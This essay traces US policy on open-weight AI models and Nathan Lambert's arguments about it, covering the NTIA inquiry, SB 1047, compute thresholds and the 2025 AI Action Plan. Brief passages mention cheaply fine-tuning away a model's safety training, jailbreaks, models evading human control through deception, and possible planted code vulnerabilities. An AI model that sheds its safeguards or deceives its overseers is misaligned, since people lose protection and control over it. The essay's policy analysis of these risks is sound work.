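# Nathan Lambert on US federal policy toward open-weight AI models, from the NTIA inquiry to the 2025 AI Action Plan

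## The federal inquiry into open model weights and Ai2's part in it, 2023 to early 2024

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, anyone can download. The US government opened a formal inquiry into such models after President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The Trump administration returned to the subject in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and a dispute over restricting these models followed in 2026. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes about them, has argued for open models for most of that time.

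Lambert began a doctorate at Berkeley in 2017 to work on microscopic machines, switched to AI, and finished in 2022. He then joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and in October 2023 moved to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit in Seattle created by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. He tells this story in *Farewell Ai2*, which he wrote for his newsletter, Interconnects, when he left around the start of June 2026. He specialises in post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model that can already predict text to follow instructions and give better answers. He made RewardBench, a test for the models that score answers during that stage, and led post-training on Ai2's OLMo models. In *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*, Lambert gives his current job as executive director of Trillium Labs, a non-profit that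 works on open science for frontier AI. He also discloses paid advisory work for two companies, Mercor and Arcee AI. Some of that work is on open-source strategy, which is relevant to his views on policy.

### What changes when weights are public

A language model's weights are the numbers it uses to calculate output from input. Companies that keep them private run the model on their own servers and let customers use it through a website or an API (a channel for one program to send requests to another). *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) is the best government account of what changes when a developer publishes the weights instead. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, ended its inquiry with this report.

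Anyone who has a model's weights can alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a fairly small set of new examples at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning can help a model handle a neglected language, but it can also stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Researchers whom NTIA cites stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while keeping its performance. Users can also get round the safeguards on closed models with certain prompts ("jailbreaks"), and some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an API. But a company that runs its own model can filter the data customers send and add safety examples to their fine-tuning, defences that do not work reliably once the weights are released.

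The developer also cannot take the model back after release. A hosting site can delete its copy, but everyone who has already downloaded the weights can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

Users can also run an open-weight model wherever they like. A hospital can use one on patient records without sending those records to anyone, but malicious users get the same privacy. In its comment to NTIA, OpenAI described working with Microsoft to catch state-backed hackers who were using its models, and pointed out that hackers with the weights could have run the model on their own machines, out of sight. Very large or heavily used models are a partial exception because they tend to need commercial data centres, where NTIA thought legal tools such as takedown requests might be more effective.

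A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code, whereas an open-weight model may come without the data or code. Ai2 is one of the few organisations that release all three. It released OLMo 7B on 1 February 2024, three weeks before NTIA asked for comments, and Axios' *Allen Institute for AI releases fully open-source large language model* (2024) noted that Ai2 was going further than most companies with open models. The difference matters mainly for research. Scientists can study how a model behaves with the weights alone, but they need the training data to trace that behaviour to something in its training text. EleutherAI, another non-profit that publishes everything, gave NTIA a good example. Google researchers had written that their study of how language models memorise text depended on EleutherAI's complete release of a dataset and the models trained on it.

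### The executive order of October 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on 30 October 2023. Its central term is the dual-use foundation model. To count as one, a model must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data itself, without human labels), contain at least tens of billions of parameters, and apply across many contexts. It must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order has three examples of such tasks:

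- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, for powerful cyberattacks
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation

Adding safeguards does not exempt a model from the definition. The phrase about easy modification matters a lot for open models, because publishing the weights lets others modify them.

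The order's compute threshold is in a separate section, 4.2. That section required companies developing dual-use foundation models to report to the government on their training runs, on who holds the weights and how they protect them, and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The Commerce Department was to write technical criteria for which models this covered. Until it did, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data. Exceeding the threshold triggered only the reporting requirement, and the order did not forbid anyone to publish weights.

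Ai2's best-known release, OLMo 7B, was far below the order's general reporting threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. OLMo 7B has about 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2.5 × 10^12), or roughly 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of the threshold. The model was also too small to meet the order's definition, so Ai2 had no reporting burden for it. But the Secretary of Commerce could change the threshold, and Ai2 still had to worry about where the policy might go next. Later in 2024, Lambert criticized compute thresholds in general.

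Section 4.6, which covered open weights, gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public, report to the president on the risks and benefits of dual-use foundation models with widely available weights, and recommend policies. The job went to NTIA.

### What NTIA asked

NTIA published its request for comment on 21 February 2024, with a deadline of 27 March. The official version appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February, which left a month to answer a very long list of questions. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) has nine groups of them. The questions are fairly neutral, but the introduction leans a little towards openness, with three paragraphs on the benefits of open models and one on the risks.

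NTIA asked whether weights become "widely available" when 10,000 entities have them, when a million do, or only when they are on the open internet. It also asked for forecasts, such as how long an open model takes to match a given closed one. Commenters were asked to compare the risks of open models with those of closed models and of other software and information resources, and to address benefits for competition, scientific research, safety and national security. NTIA wanted to know whether anyone can regain control of weights after release, at what cost, and how reliably. It asked whether sites like Hugging Face and GitHub should refuse models that fail some safety standard, and who would write that standard. It also asked whether the 10^26 cutoff would remain a useful measure of risk in the long term, and whether it should look at models outside the order's definition.

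Two of NTIA's questions were directly relevant to the kind of model Ai2 makes. The agency asked how the risks and the benefits change when the training data or source code is available along with the weights.

### Marginal risk and the 332 comments

By 5 April, NTIA (2024) had reported receiving more than 300 comments, and its July report gives the total as 332. They came from AI companies, civil-liberties groups, universities, trade associations and individuals. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* highlights several, including one from New America's Open Technology Institute, which wanted federal agencies to coordinate in support of open models as a counterweight to a few dominant companies.

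Marginal risk was the main idea that shaped the debate. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, including researchers at Stanford and Princeton, asked NTIA to judge open models by how much they increase risk relative to closed models or existing technology such as search engines. For example, releasing an open model that explains how to write a phishing email adds little risk if a closed chatbot will do the same or a web search turns up a good template.

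The comparison depends on evidence, and in 2024 there was little of it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that none of the small studies so far had tested a large model deliberately trained on virology papers, or language models combined with specialised tools for biological design. Without such tests, the lack of a positive result is very weak evidence of safety.

NTIA reported that commenters generally accepted the framework, and its notes quote support from Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce and Johns Hopkins, among others. The agency's own version has three conditions, and a risk or benefit counts as marginal only if it meets all of them:

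1. It differs in size between models with public weights and models without them.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for smaller models or non-AI technology.
3. It comes from models yet to be released, over and above what models already in circulation make possible.

The third condition exists because nobody can recall released weights, so a restriction mostly affects future models. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases in risk might all pass even if the total increase is large. NTIA added that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. It also conceded that most research examines models already released, so evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release.

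So agreement on the standard did not settle who had the burden of proof. GitHub told NTIA that the available evidence did not support government restrictions. Databricks, a data and AI company that releases open models, went further and argued that open weights should be allowed "even at the frontier level" because the benefits substantially outweigh the marginal risks. Both companies treated release as the default and wanted evidence before anyone restricted it.

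Anthony Barrett, commenting as an individual, argued for the opposite default, in which developers would first offer a model through controlled access, watch for harm over a sufficient period, and publish the weights only once they were confident that they could manage the risks. RAND, a research organisation, also pointed to structured access, usually through an API, as a way to keep many of the benefits of openness with less danger. Johns Hopkins did not want export controls on open models in 2024, but it wanted the government to have them ready. To show why, its comment cited Evo, an open model of DNA that had been public for less than a month when someone fine-tuned it on proteins from a class of viruses that infect humans. Evo has 7 billion parameters, the same as the first OLMo, so both were below the order's size limit.

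In its comment, The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, drew on a paper by Sayash Kapoor, Bommasani and others to describe a harm that was already happening. Pornography made with offshoots of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, had spread across the internet, and some of it resembled real people who had not consented. NTIA cites the same paper on why open models increase the marginal risk of this abuse. The paper is one of the main sources of the marginal-risk framework, so the framework does not always favour openness. The largest version of Stable Diffusion then available had about 3 billion parameters, so a definition that starts at tens of billions excludes it. This seems to me one of the clearest faults in the scope Biden's order gave the inquiry.

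The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, based its case for caution more on trends and on China. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, accepted that open weights bring some of the benefits of open-source software, but stressed that the two differ in important ways. NTIA quotes CNAS on Chinese laboratories that had followed Llama's design and Meta's training methods to build models of their own that performed about as well. This is some evidence of a geopolitical downside, but weaker evidence for restricting weights in particular, because architectures and training methods also spread through published papers.

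Others worried about risks for which no track record could exist. The comment from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley (MIRI, 2024) focused on the chance that humans would lose control of powerful autonomous systems. This was the order's third example, but NTIA called it speculative and said it could not yet discuss it in any depth. A framework based on measured differences between existing technologies was never likely to be much use for assessing this risk, whatever the merits of MIRI's concern.

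Commenters also disagreed about how far open models trailed closed ones. The lag matters because it is the warning time before a downloadable model may be able to do what the best closed model can do now. The Center for AI Policy put the lag at about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI put it at six months to a year. Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, argued that the gap was closing, from about 28 months between OpenAI's GPT-2 and an open equivalent to about eight months between GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Withers thought that rising costs and growing secrecy could widen the gap again. Meta said that nobody could give a general estimate, and EleutherAI said that the gap depended on funding which a handful of rich people could withdraw at whim.

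### Ai2 in the record

It is unclear whether Ai2 filed a comment. The first 254 endnotes of NTIA's report quote dozens of commenters, but none cites a submission from Ai2. No copy has turned up elsewhere, so this report cannot describe any arguments or signatories.

NTIA's documents mention Ai2 and Lambert only briefly. The request for comment names the Allen Institute for AI, alongside Google, Meta, Stability AI, Mistral and EleutherAI, as a developer whose public models had helped create an increasingly open ecosystem. The July report has a similar list, with a note that naming an organisation implies no judgement of it. Lambert appears once, as first author in a citation of the RewardBench paper, among the sources on auditing and testing models.

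Other groups did make the case for full openness to NTIA. Hugging Face wrote that maximally open systems, with training data and evaluation methods as well as weights, help outsiders find flaws and biases. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group said the benefits of open weights would be greatest if developers released training data too. Ai2 would presumably have agreed with both, but that is a guess.

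There is also no basis for crediting Lambert with a submission. He had been at Ai2 for less than six months when the comment period closed. He wrote in Interconnects that he did some basic post-training for the first OLMo and generally tried to be helpful. Ai2's views on federal policy are easier to document from March 2025, when Ai2 (2025) published the recommendations it had sent to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) for the AI Action Plan.

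## The NTIA report of July 2024 and Lambert's arguments that year

NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024. It had found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that point or to rule out restrictions permanently. In its press release, NTIA (2024) described this as "embracing openness" in AI, while the headline of its fact sheet from the same day included monitoring. Both descriptions are fair, because developers could go on publishing weights while the government monitored the results and kept the option of restricting them later.

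The agency weighed three policies: restricting weights, monitoring models while building the capacity to respond, or leaving open models alone and perhaps subsidising them. It rejected restriction partly because a ban would cut off research that could show whether a ban was needed. A ban might also push investment and talent to countries with looser rules. Under a hands-off policy, officials would understand new dangers less well and have fewer ways to reduce them. NTIA also wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. That was probably the strongest evidence against restriction in 2024, although Johns Hopkins had warned the agency that the studies on biological risk were small.

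### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA's plan had three steps, the first of which was to collect evidence. The agency was at least as interested in closed models as in open ones, because open models tend to match the best closed models within months or years. It wanted the government to encourage audits of leading closed models, and to require them where it had the authority. Agencies would keep a file on each risk, with indicators to watch, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses.

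NTIA works through one such file in an appendix, on the risk that AI lets more people make a weapon. Its grid combines how much training a person needs to build the weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it using a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If an average adult could do it even with heavily regulated materials, the only response in the grid is to restrict both open weights and access to closed models. NTIA offered this only as an illustration, but it had clearly thought about when restriction might make sense.

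The second step is to evaluate the evidence, and its most useful idea is the "policymaking runway", the time between leading closed models gaining a capability and open models gaining it. Nobody can recall released weights, so a restriction has to come during that gap. Most estimates from commenters ranged from six months to a year and a half. That is a short time for a government to test a closed model, decide that the result is alarming, find the legal authority and write a rule, especially as some commenters thought the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

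The third step is to act if the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. The options range from a complete ban on distributing a model to rules that let the public use it only on someone else's servers. NTIA thought such restrictions would impose substantial burdens and should require significant evidence of risk. It did not settle whether existing law, such as export controls, would permit them. It added that the best way to reduce risk would often be to act downstream of the weights, for example by controlling dangerous physical materials or improving filters for phishing emails.

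### Lambert on SB 1047

Lambert had set out his own views two weeks earlier, on 17 July, in an essay for Interconnects, *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*. Its main target was SB 1047, a California bill that Senator Scott Wiener had introduced and the state Senate had passed by 32 votes to 1. Lambert mentioned NTIA in one sentence, writing that most of the comments to the agency had warned of things that people were now debating in SB 1047. He gave no count, and several commenters had wanted more caution about open weights, so "most" is probably his impression.

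When he wrote, the bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to a summary by the law firm Foley. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an official analysis from June, explains that before training such a model, a developer would need a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer could not release the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable.

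Lambert relayed two complaints about the bill's effect on open models. The first, that small developers could not afford to comply, is a weak objection to a bill with a $100 million floor. He took more seriously the complaint that developers who published weights might be liable for what other people did with modified copies. The bill's text partly supports this. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative of the original model unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly 80% of what Meta spent on pre-training its largest Llama 3.1 model. Hardly anyone fine-tunes on that scale, so the original developer would have had to provide reasonable safeguards against critical harm from practically every modified copy. The committee replied that the shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, and that the risk assessments resembled what developers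 already claimed to do. This answers the fear of a compulsory kill switch in downloaded models, but not the concern about liability for modified copies.

He also disliked the idea of unelected officials deciding which models developers must report. From 2027, a new state division could have changed the compute threshold, though only the legislature could have changed the $100 million floor.

### The case against compute thresholds

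Lambert thought compute thresholds were messy and a very poor guide to what a model can do for a user. He noted that people were still guessing where the executive order's 10^26 figure had come from, and that some suspected it was just above the level of GPT-4. He found California's version, SB 1047, much more reasonable because it added a cost test. The main defence of thresholds from that period is *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a developer could have exceeded the compute threshold without meeting SB 1047's cost test.

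One of Lambert's objections was that operations are very hard to measure, because the chips in a data centre run far below their theoretical speed. This is a real problem for a regulator who estimates operations from the hardware. An Nvidia A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, and half as many at half speed. But a regulator can estimate operations from the model instead, without knowing how fast the chips ran.

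Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released six days after Lambert's essay, is a good example. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The same estimate as for OLMo 7B gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Meta's paper on the model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has the same figure. Meta may well have used the same formula, so the match is not an independent check. Still, the calculation takes one line and two numbers that any developer knows. Heim and Koessler concede that there is no standard method, but they point out that the details matter little when training compute grows about fourfold each year.

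The example supports Lambert more on whether thresholds catch the right models, because it shows that a threshold can miss a model quite close to the frontier. The newsletter Understanding AI, in *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, called Llama 3.1 405B by far the most powerful open-weight model yet released. On GPQA, a test of hard science questions, Meta reported a score of 51.1%, against 53.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 59.4% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yet Meta had used only 38% of the operations needed to bring the model under the order's reporting rule or SB 1047.

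Thresholds could still work. The European Union's AI Act sets its line at 10^25, which Llama 3.1 405B exceeded almost fourfold, so a lower threshold would have covered the model. Missing it was also a failure only if the model was dangerous, and its test scores do not settle that. Compute was still a rough guide to capability, too. Meta used almost 50 times as much for Llama 3.1 405B as for its largest Llama 2 model and got a much better model, though better data also helped.

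Lambert's best argument was that developers would find ways around limits on training compute. He wrote that if regulators limited his, he would use more compute for inference (running the finished model), train specialised models and network them together, or find sparser and more efficient ways to train.

Later events supported the point about inference. About two months later, OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it runs for longer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimates that a model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^27 if its users scaled up inference 10,000-fold. Ord acknowledges that many techniques stop helping well before that point, but he still thinks the trend could make the whole approach unworkable. He also concludes that if users have to pay for huge amounts of inference, open weights become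 less valuable to them, as well as less dangerous.

Some evidence also supports the point about sparse training. Sparse models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and only those active parameters count towards compute. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active at once. By the same formula, training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a twenty-ninth of the figure for the Llama model, which has almost the same total size. The list does not compare the two models' capabilities, so it shows only how far the operation count can fall.

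Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They call training compute a very crude proxy for risk, because compute imperfectly predicts a model's training error, which imperfectly predicts capability, which imperfectly predicts risk. But they argue that compute is the best first filter, because developers can estimate it before training starts and cloud providers can check it without seeing inside the model. They think regulators should look at any model that exceeds the compute threshold, and that tests of the model should then largely decide what its developer has to do.

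This is a good defence of the executive order, whose threshold triggered only reporting. It works less well for SB 1047, which required a shutdown capability and a safety protocol for every model above the threshold, whatever tests might find. Lambert's essay does not address the filter argument, which is a serious gap because a filter is what defenders of thresholds propose.

NTIA took a position close to Heim and Koessler's. It wrote that operation counts give rough estimates of capability and can serve as "a first step" in choosing models for further scrutiny. But it warned that any numerical threshold may go out of date. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B beats Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, although only the older model is large enough to meet the order's definition. After reviewing the literature, Ansari (2026) similarly concluded in *Beyond Training* that thresholds are useful for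 screening models but cannot govern what happens after training.

### Regulating systems instead of models

Lambert wanted the law to hold developers responsible only for known harms native to the model, and to address everything else by regulating the systems that deploy it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system with a language model at its core and many other models around it. A company that runs such a system can stretch the meaning of "a model" to suit the rule it faces. People who work on open models just download, fine-tune and run them, so a rule on models affects them directly. Lambert also expected that closed systems had caused most of the harm from language models so far, which made it seem unfair to burden open developers more. He gave no data for this, but it is plausible because many more people used closed systems.

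Others made related arguments. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), from the research company Answer.AI, traced the bill's problems to its failure to define "deploy" and "release", and proposed using "release" for making weights and code available. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. He also warned that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. He still supported regulation, writing that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

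Lambert's proposal would be hard to enforce. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, replied that if developers can build dangerous systems and the law only restricts their use, nobody can enforce the restriction on users, let alone on the systems. This objection is particularly strong for open weights, because someone who wants help with a bioweapon will run the model at home and ignore the rules. Regulating the system makes sense when a bank screens loan applications with an open model, since the bank is easy to find and has a lot to lose. But SB 1047 was about harms like bioweapons, which Lambert's proposal would do little to prevent.

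### China and Lambert's own list

Lambert also warned that anything that slowed American open models would heavily favour China. He pointed to a steady flow of Chinese open-weight models, including Yi, Qwen and DeepSeek. He thought that the US losing control of open-source AI through its own regulation was a bigger threat than Chinese infiltration of national labs. NTIA agreed that restrictions might strengthen adversaries, but thought they might also stop countries of concern from building on American models.

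SB 1047 was an odd target for this warning, because the models Lambert said the open ecosystem needed were relatively small, at 7 to 70 billion parameters, and well below the bill's threshold. The bill could still have affected them indirectly, since Meta used Llama 3.1 405B to improve its smaller models. Newsom vetoed the bill, but by July 2025 Lambert was reporting that most startups building on open models used Qwen. Competition had moved in the direction he warned about, even without the regulation he feared.

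To his credit, he also said what he would regulate, starting from a list by the AI researcher Andrew Ng:

- child sexual abuse material and non-consensual deepfakes, with action on models, data and distribution
- watermarks for human content, since AI content would be too common to mark reliably
- privacy, including a right to have personal data deleted
- infrastructure to give researchers access to the most advanced models, without leaving AI companies to choose who gets it

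A reader commented that much of this looked impossible to enforce on someone who has the weights. That is a fair objection to a right of deletion, because nobody can remove personal data from copies of a model already on other people's computers. The objection is weaker against the rest, since social media companies can take down deepfakes whichever model produced them, and marking human content does not require cooperation from people who run open models. The last item is close to NTIA's recommendation that independent researchers get access to certain closed models.

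### The NAIRR and a test for new models

In November 2024, after Trump's election victory, Lambert wrote *Saving the National AI Research Resource & my AI policy outlook*. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a federal programme that gives researchers computing power, data and access to models. Biden's order had launched it as a pilot under the National Science Foundation, with funding only until the end of 2024. NTIA had called it a promising way to subsidise open models.

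Lambert, who had used API credits from the pilot in his own work, thought academic researchers were rapidly losing touch with the systems that mattered, and that the same help might be useless in five years. He did not want the government to train a national language model, since most of the money would go to Nvidia. He preferred shared infrastructure focused tightly on language models, with a bigger role for the Department of Energy, which has the most relevant experience of running large computers. He expected the programme to end on 1 January 2025 unless Congress acted, though he said he would be happy to be wrong. The pilot was still running in July 2025, when the AI Action Plan proposed to build on it.

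Lambert states his view of risk most clearly in the same essay. A news story had suggested that China was using American open-weight models to build weapons. Lambert dismissed it because the model was an old 13-billion-parameter Llama. He wrote that what matters is whether the newest open models enable abilities that previous models, mostly meaning open ones, did not. This is very close to NTIA's condition that a marginal risk must go beyond what models already in circulation allow.

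The test is a sensible reply to that news story but too narrow as a general rule. A new model might make nothing new possible but still let an amateur do what used to require a doctorate. NTIA's weapons grid would capture that change because it covers who can build the weapon as well as whether anyone can.

### His verdict on the report

Lambert returned to NTIA's report only briefly, in July 2025, in *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*. He wrote that the report was "far more positive on open models" than Biden's order, but much less able to set the agenda. He thought the order had barely dealt with open models, except by grouping them with other models that needed testing before release if they passed 10^26 operations.

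This gives too little credit to the order, which commissioned NTIA's report. The order also required developers to report their test results, but not to pass a test before release.

His praise for the report needs qualification too. NTIA was warmer about open models than the order had been, and it suggested subsidies and research into their benefits. But it also kept the option of banning the release of some weights, and it wanted to build the monitoring that could justify a ban. The report gave developers in 2024 reason to feel safe about their next release, but not about all later ones.

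Lambert was right about the agenda. NTIA could only make recommendations, and most of them depended on expertise and monitoring that the government had not yet built. Biden had less than six months left in office when the report came out, and Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back.

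## The 2025 AI Action Plan and Lambert's assessment of it

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed another that called for an AI Action Plan. OSTP took ideas from the public from 6 February to 15 March 2025. NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research and helped run the consultation, has posted 10,068 responses, about thirty times as many as NTIA received on open weights. The White House's preferences were fairly obvious from the request, whose stated aims were to enhance American "AI dominance" and to stop "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies.

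Lambert co-authored Ai2's response. In a summary published on 19 March, Ai2 recommended that the government fund a "truly open ecosystem", in which several types of institution would share models, data and code. It also recommended that regulators avoid burdensome requirements on open-source AI, and warned that with too many rules at home, the breakthroughs would happen overseas.

The request about rules was easy to grant because Biden's order had been revoked, no federal rule restricted open weights, and OSTP's call for comments already used much the same language. The request for funding was harder to grant, and Ai2, which makes fully open models, had an obvious interest in it.

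Many other respondents also supported open-source AI. Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) quotes IBM, which argued that open-source AI would bring more benefits than security risks, and OpenAI, which called the choice between open and closed models a false one. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, went further than Ai2's summary by asking the government to prioritize open models in its own work.

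### From American DeepSeek to ATOM

On 4 July 2025, less than three weeks before the Plan came out, Lambert argued in *The American DeepSeek Project*, on Interconnects, that funding should go towards building a fully open American model within two years. It would match the scale of V3 and R1, open-weight models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released under a permissive licence and that were close to the best closed ones. He estimated the cost at $100 million to $500 million, mostly for computing power.

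Lambert wanted fully open models to reach 2025-level capabilities by 2027, and did not expect them to match the best closed models of that year. Even this was ambitious, since he thought the best fully open models were only just catching up with the original GPT-4. Based on recent trends, he gave the idea a "diminishing, minute probability".

Lambert wanted fully open American models, even though open weights alone would be much easier to get. His first reason was research. Google had openly published the Transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, and he expected the next breakthrough of that kind to build on Chinese work unless American researchers had strong models they fully understood. His other reason was trust. He argued that nobody can prove a Chinese model will never leave vulnerabilities in the code it writes, although he thought it very unlikely that one would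 do so in the near term. He also thought fine-tuning a Chinese model could not fix many of the practical problems with relying on one.

The trust argument for fully open models is weaker than the research argument. Nobody can prove that a large model has no planted flaws, even if the model is fully open. Published training data would make a flaw easier to find, but there are trillions of words to search. An American open-weight model would already remove most of the worry about the Chinese government. Lambert conceded that some of his plan would work with open weights alone, so the case for fully open models depends mainly on research.

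A month later he renamed the project ATOM, for American Truly Open Models, and turned it into a public campaign for signatures. *Towards American Truly Open Models*, on Interconnects, recommends that the US maintain at least one laboratory that trains open models on 10,000 or more leading processors (GPUs). It counts at least five Chinese laboratories releasing open models that match or surpass the best American ones.

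Most of its evidence came from Hugging Face. Llama 2 had been downloaded about 60 million times, compared with 10 million for Qwen 1.5, an early family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. By August 2025 the leading American and Chinese developers were level at about 300 million downloads each, and the Chinese total was growing faster. More than 40% of the new fine-tuned language models each month were built on Qwen models, while Llama's share had dropped from nearly 50% in autumn 2024 to 15%. On LMArena, where users vote on answers, Chinese organisations had made all the top ten open models.

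Downloads are a rough measure of use, because an automated system can download the same model repeatedly and a company may serve millions of customers from one copy. But the counts of fine-tuned models and the quality rankings showed the same trend, so it was probably real. The day after the ATOM essay's figures were compiled, OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model that Lambert later called one of the most popular models of all time. It did not meet his goal because it was not fully open, but it showed that a large American company could find an audience for open weights without federal money.

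### The Plan's five actions on open models

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July, and Lambert published his comments on it in Interconnects the same day. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has a short section on open models. It says startups can use them without depending on a closed provider, businesses and governments can use them on data they cannot send elsewhere, and academics often need the weights and training data for rigorous experiments. It adds that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards.

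Under this section, the decision to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", and the government should create a supportive environment. The section contains nothing about monitoring the risks of open weights, which NTIA had wanted to do, although other parts of the Plan call for national-security assessments of AI. Lambert took the line about developers to mean that the government could mostly leave the big AI companies alone. He added that somebody still had to invest in organisations with no commercial reason to withhold a strong open model.

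None of the section's five recommended actions pays anyone to do that. The most novel action is to improve the financial market for computing power. A company that wants many processors must often sign a long contract with a big cloud provider, which most academics and many startups cannot afford. Lambert explained that a laboratory wanting 1,000 GPUs often had to commit for two or three years to get a low price. The Plan suggests spot markets, where a buyer pays for immediate use, and forward markets, where a buyer fixes the price of future use. Lambert liked the idea, and hoped for measures that would help small groups more than a recent tax change on AI training costs, which he thought mostly helped big companies.

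*Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* called the mechanism an intriguing black box and described one possibility, in which agencies would pool spare GPUs from several smaller cloud companies and offer them cheaply to university laboratories. The discount would matter as much as the market, because a university that can rent processors by the week still has to pay for them.

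Two more actions concern the NAIRR, the programme Lambert had tried to save in 2024. The Plan called for technology companies to provide more computing power, models, data and software through it, and for a "lean and sustainable" operation to connect more researchers to them. Lambert called this simple and thought it was largely under way. He considered the NAIRR crucial for giving small amounts of help to many people but did not think it would produce great open models.

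The Plan also directed OSTP to publish a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan to guide federal research spending. Lambert said little about this beyond calling it a logical next step. He noted that AI was one of the few subjects to gain money in the National Science Foundation's (NSF) proposed 2026 budget, but he called the wider picture for American research funding "completely dire".

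The last action asked NTIA to bring people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. Lambert had not expected this action, but he welcomed it. He wrote that American companies release few open models because doing so has little business value, and that more users might attract more investment. But the action did not specify American models, and Alibaba's Qwen was already so popular among startups that a successful campaign in 2025 could easily have led more businesses to adopt it.

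### Why one big cluster differs from many small ones

Lambert's main worry about the Plan's approach to computing power was that the government might spread it too thinly. He wrote that dividing a large pool across all of academia would leave too little in any one place to train a model.

An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose the government has 10,000 Nvidia A100 processors to give away, and somebody wants to train a model like Trinity Large, which took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. An A100 running at half its theoretical speed performs about 0.95 × 10^20 operations a week, so the job needs:

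(1.3 × 10^24) ÷ (0.95 × 10^20) ≈ 13,700 processor-weeks

If all 10,000 processors are in one place, training takes about ten days. If 200 universities get 50 each, any one of them would need more than five years, and the model would be hopelessly out of date by the end. The universities could not easily combine their shares either, because processors training a single model have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. (The sum flatters the big cluster slightly, since large clusters lose some time to that communication.)

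The small clusters would still be useful. By the same arithmetic, 50 processors could train something like the first OLMo 7B in about five months, and they could fine-tune existing models much faster. Two hundred groups would also try more ideas than one laboratory. The case for concentrating the processors depends on whether the country is short of research projects or of strong models to study. Lambert thought it was short of strong models. He warned that academics could end up with "a bunch of compute" but only models that no longer resembled those at the frontier.

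Lambert thought OSTP understood all this and had given suitable guidance. That seems generous, since the Plan never mentions where the processors should be. A spot market could let a well-funded laboratory rent a big cluster for a few weeks, but it could equally serve thousands of small customers.

### What he praised and what he missed

Lambert welcomed the Plan overall, writing that it made a clear case for more investment in open models, and "for the right reasons". He recognized that the executive branch has limited power to hand out money or make rules, and valued the Plan largely as a signal to everyone else. In the ATOM essay two weeks later, he called the Plan an inflection point in how people saw open models and wrote that it presented their benefits as far outweighing the measured risks. That reads too much into the Plan, because its section on open models does not weigh any risks.

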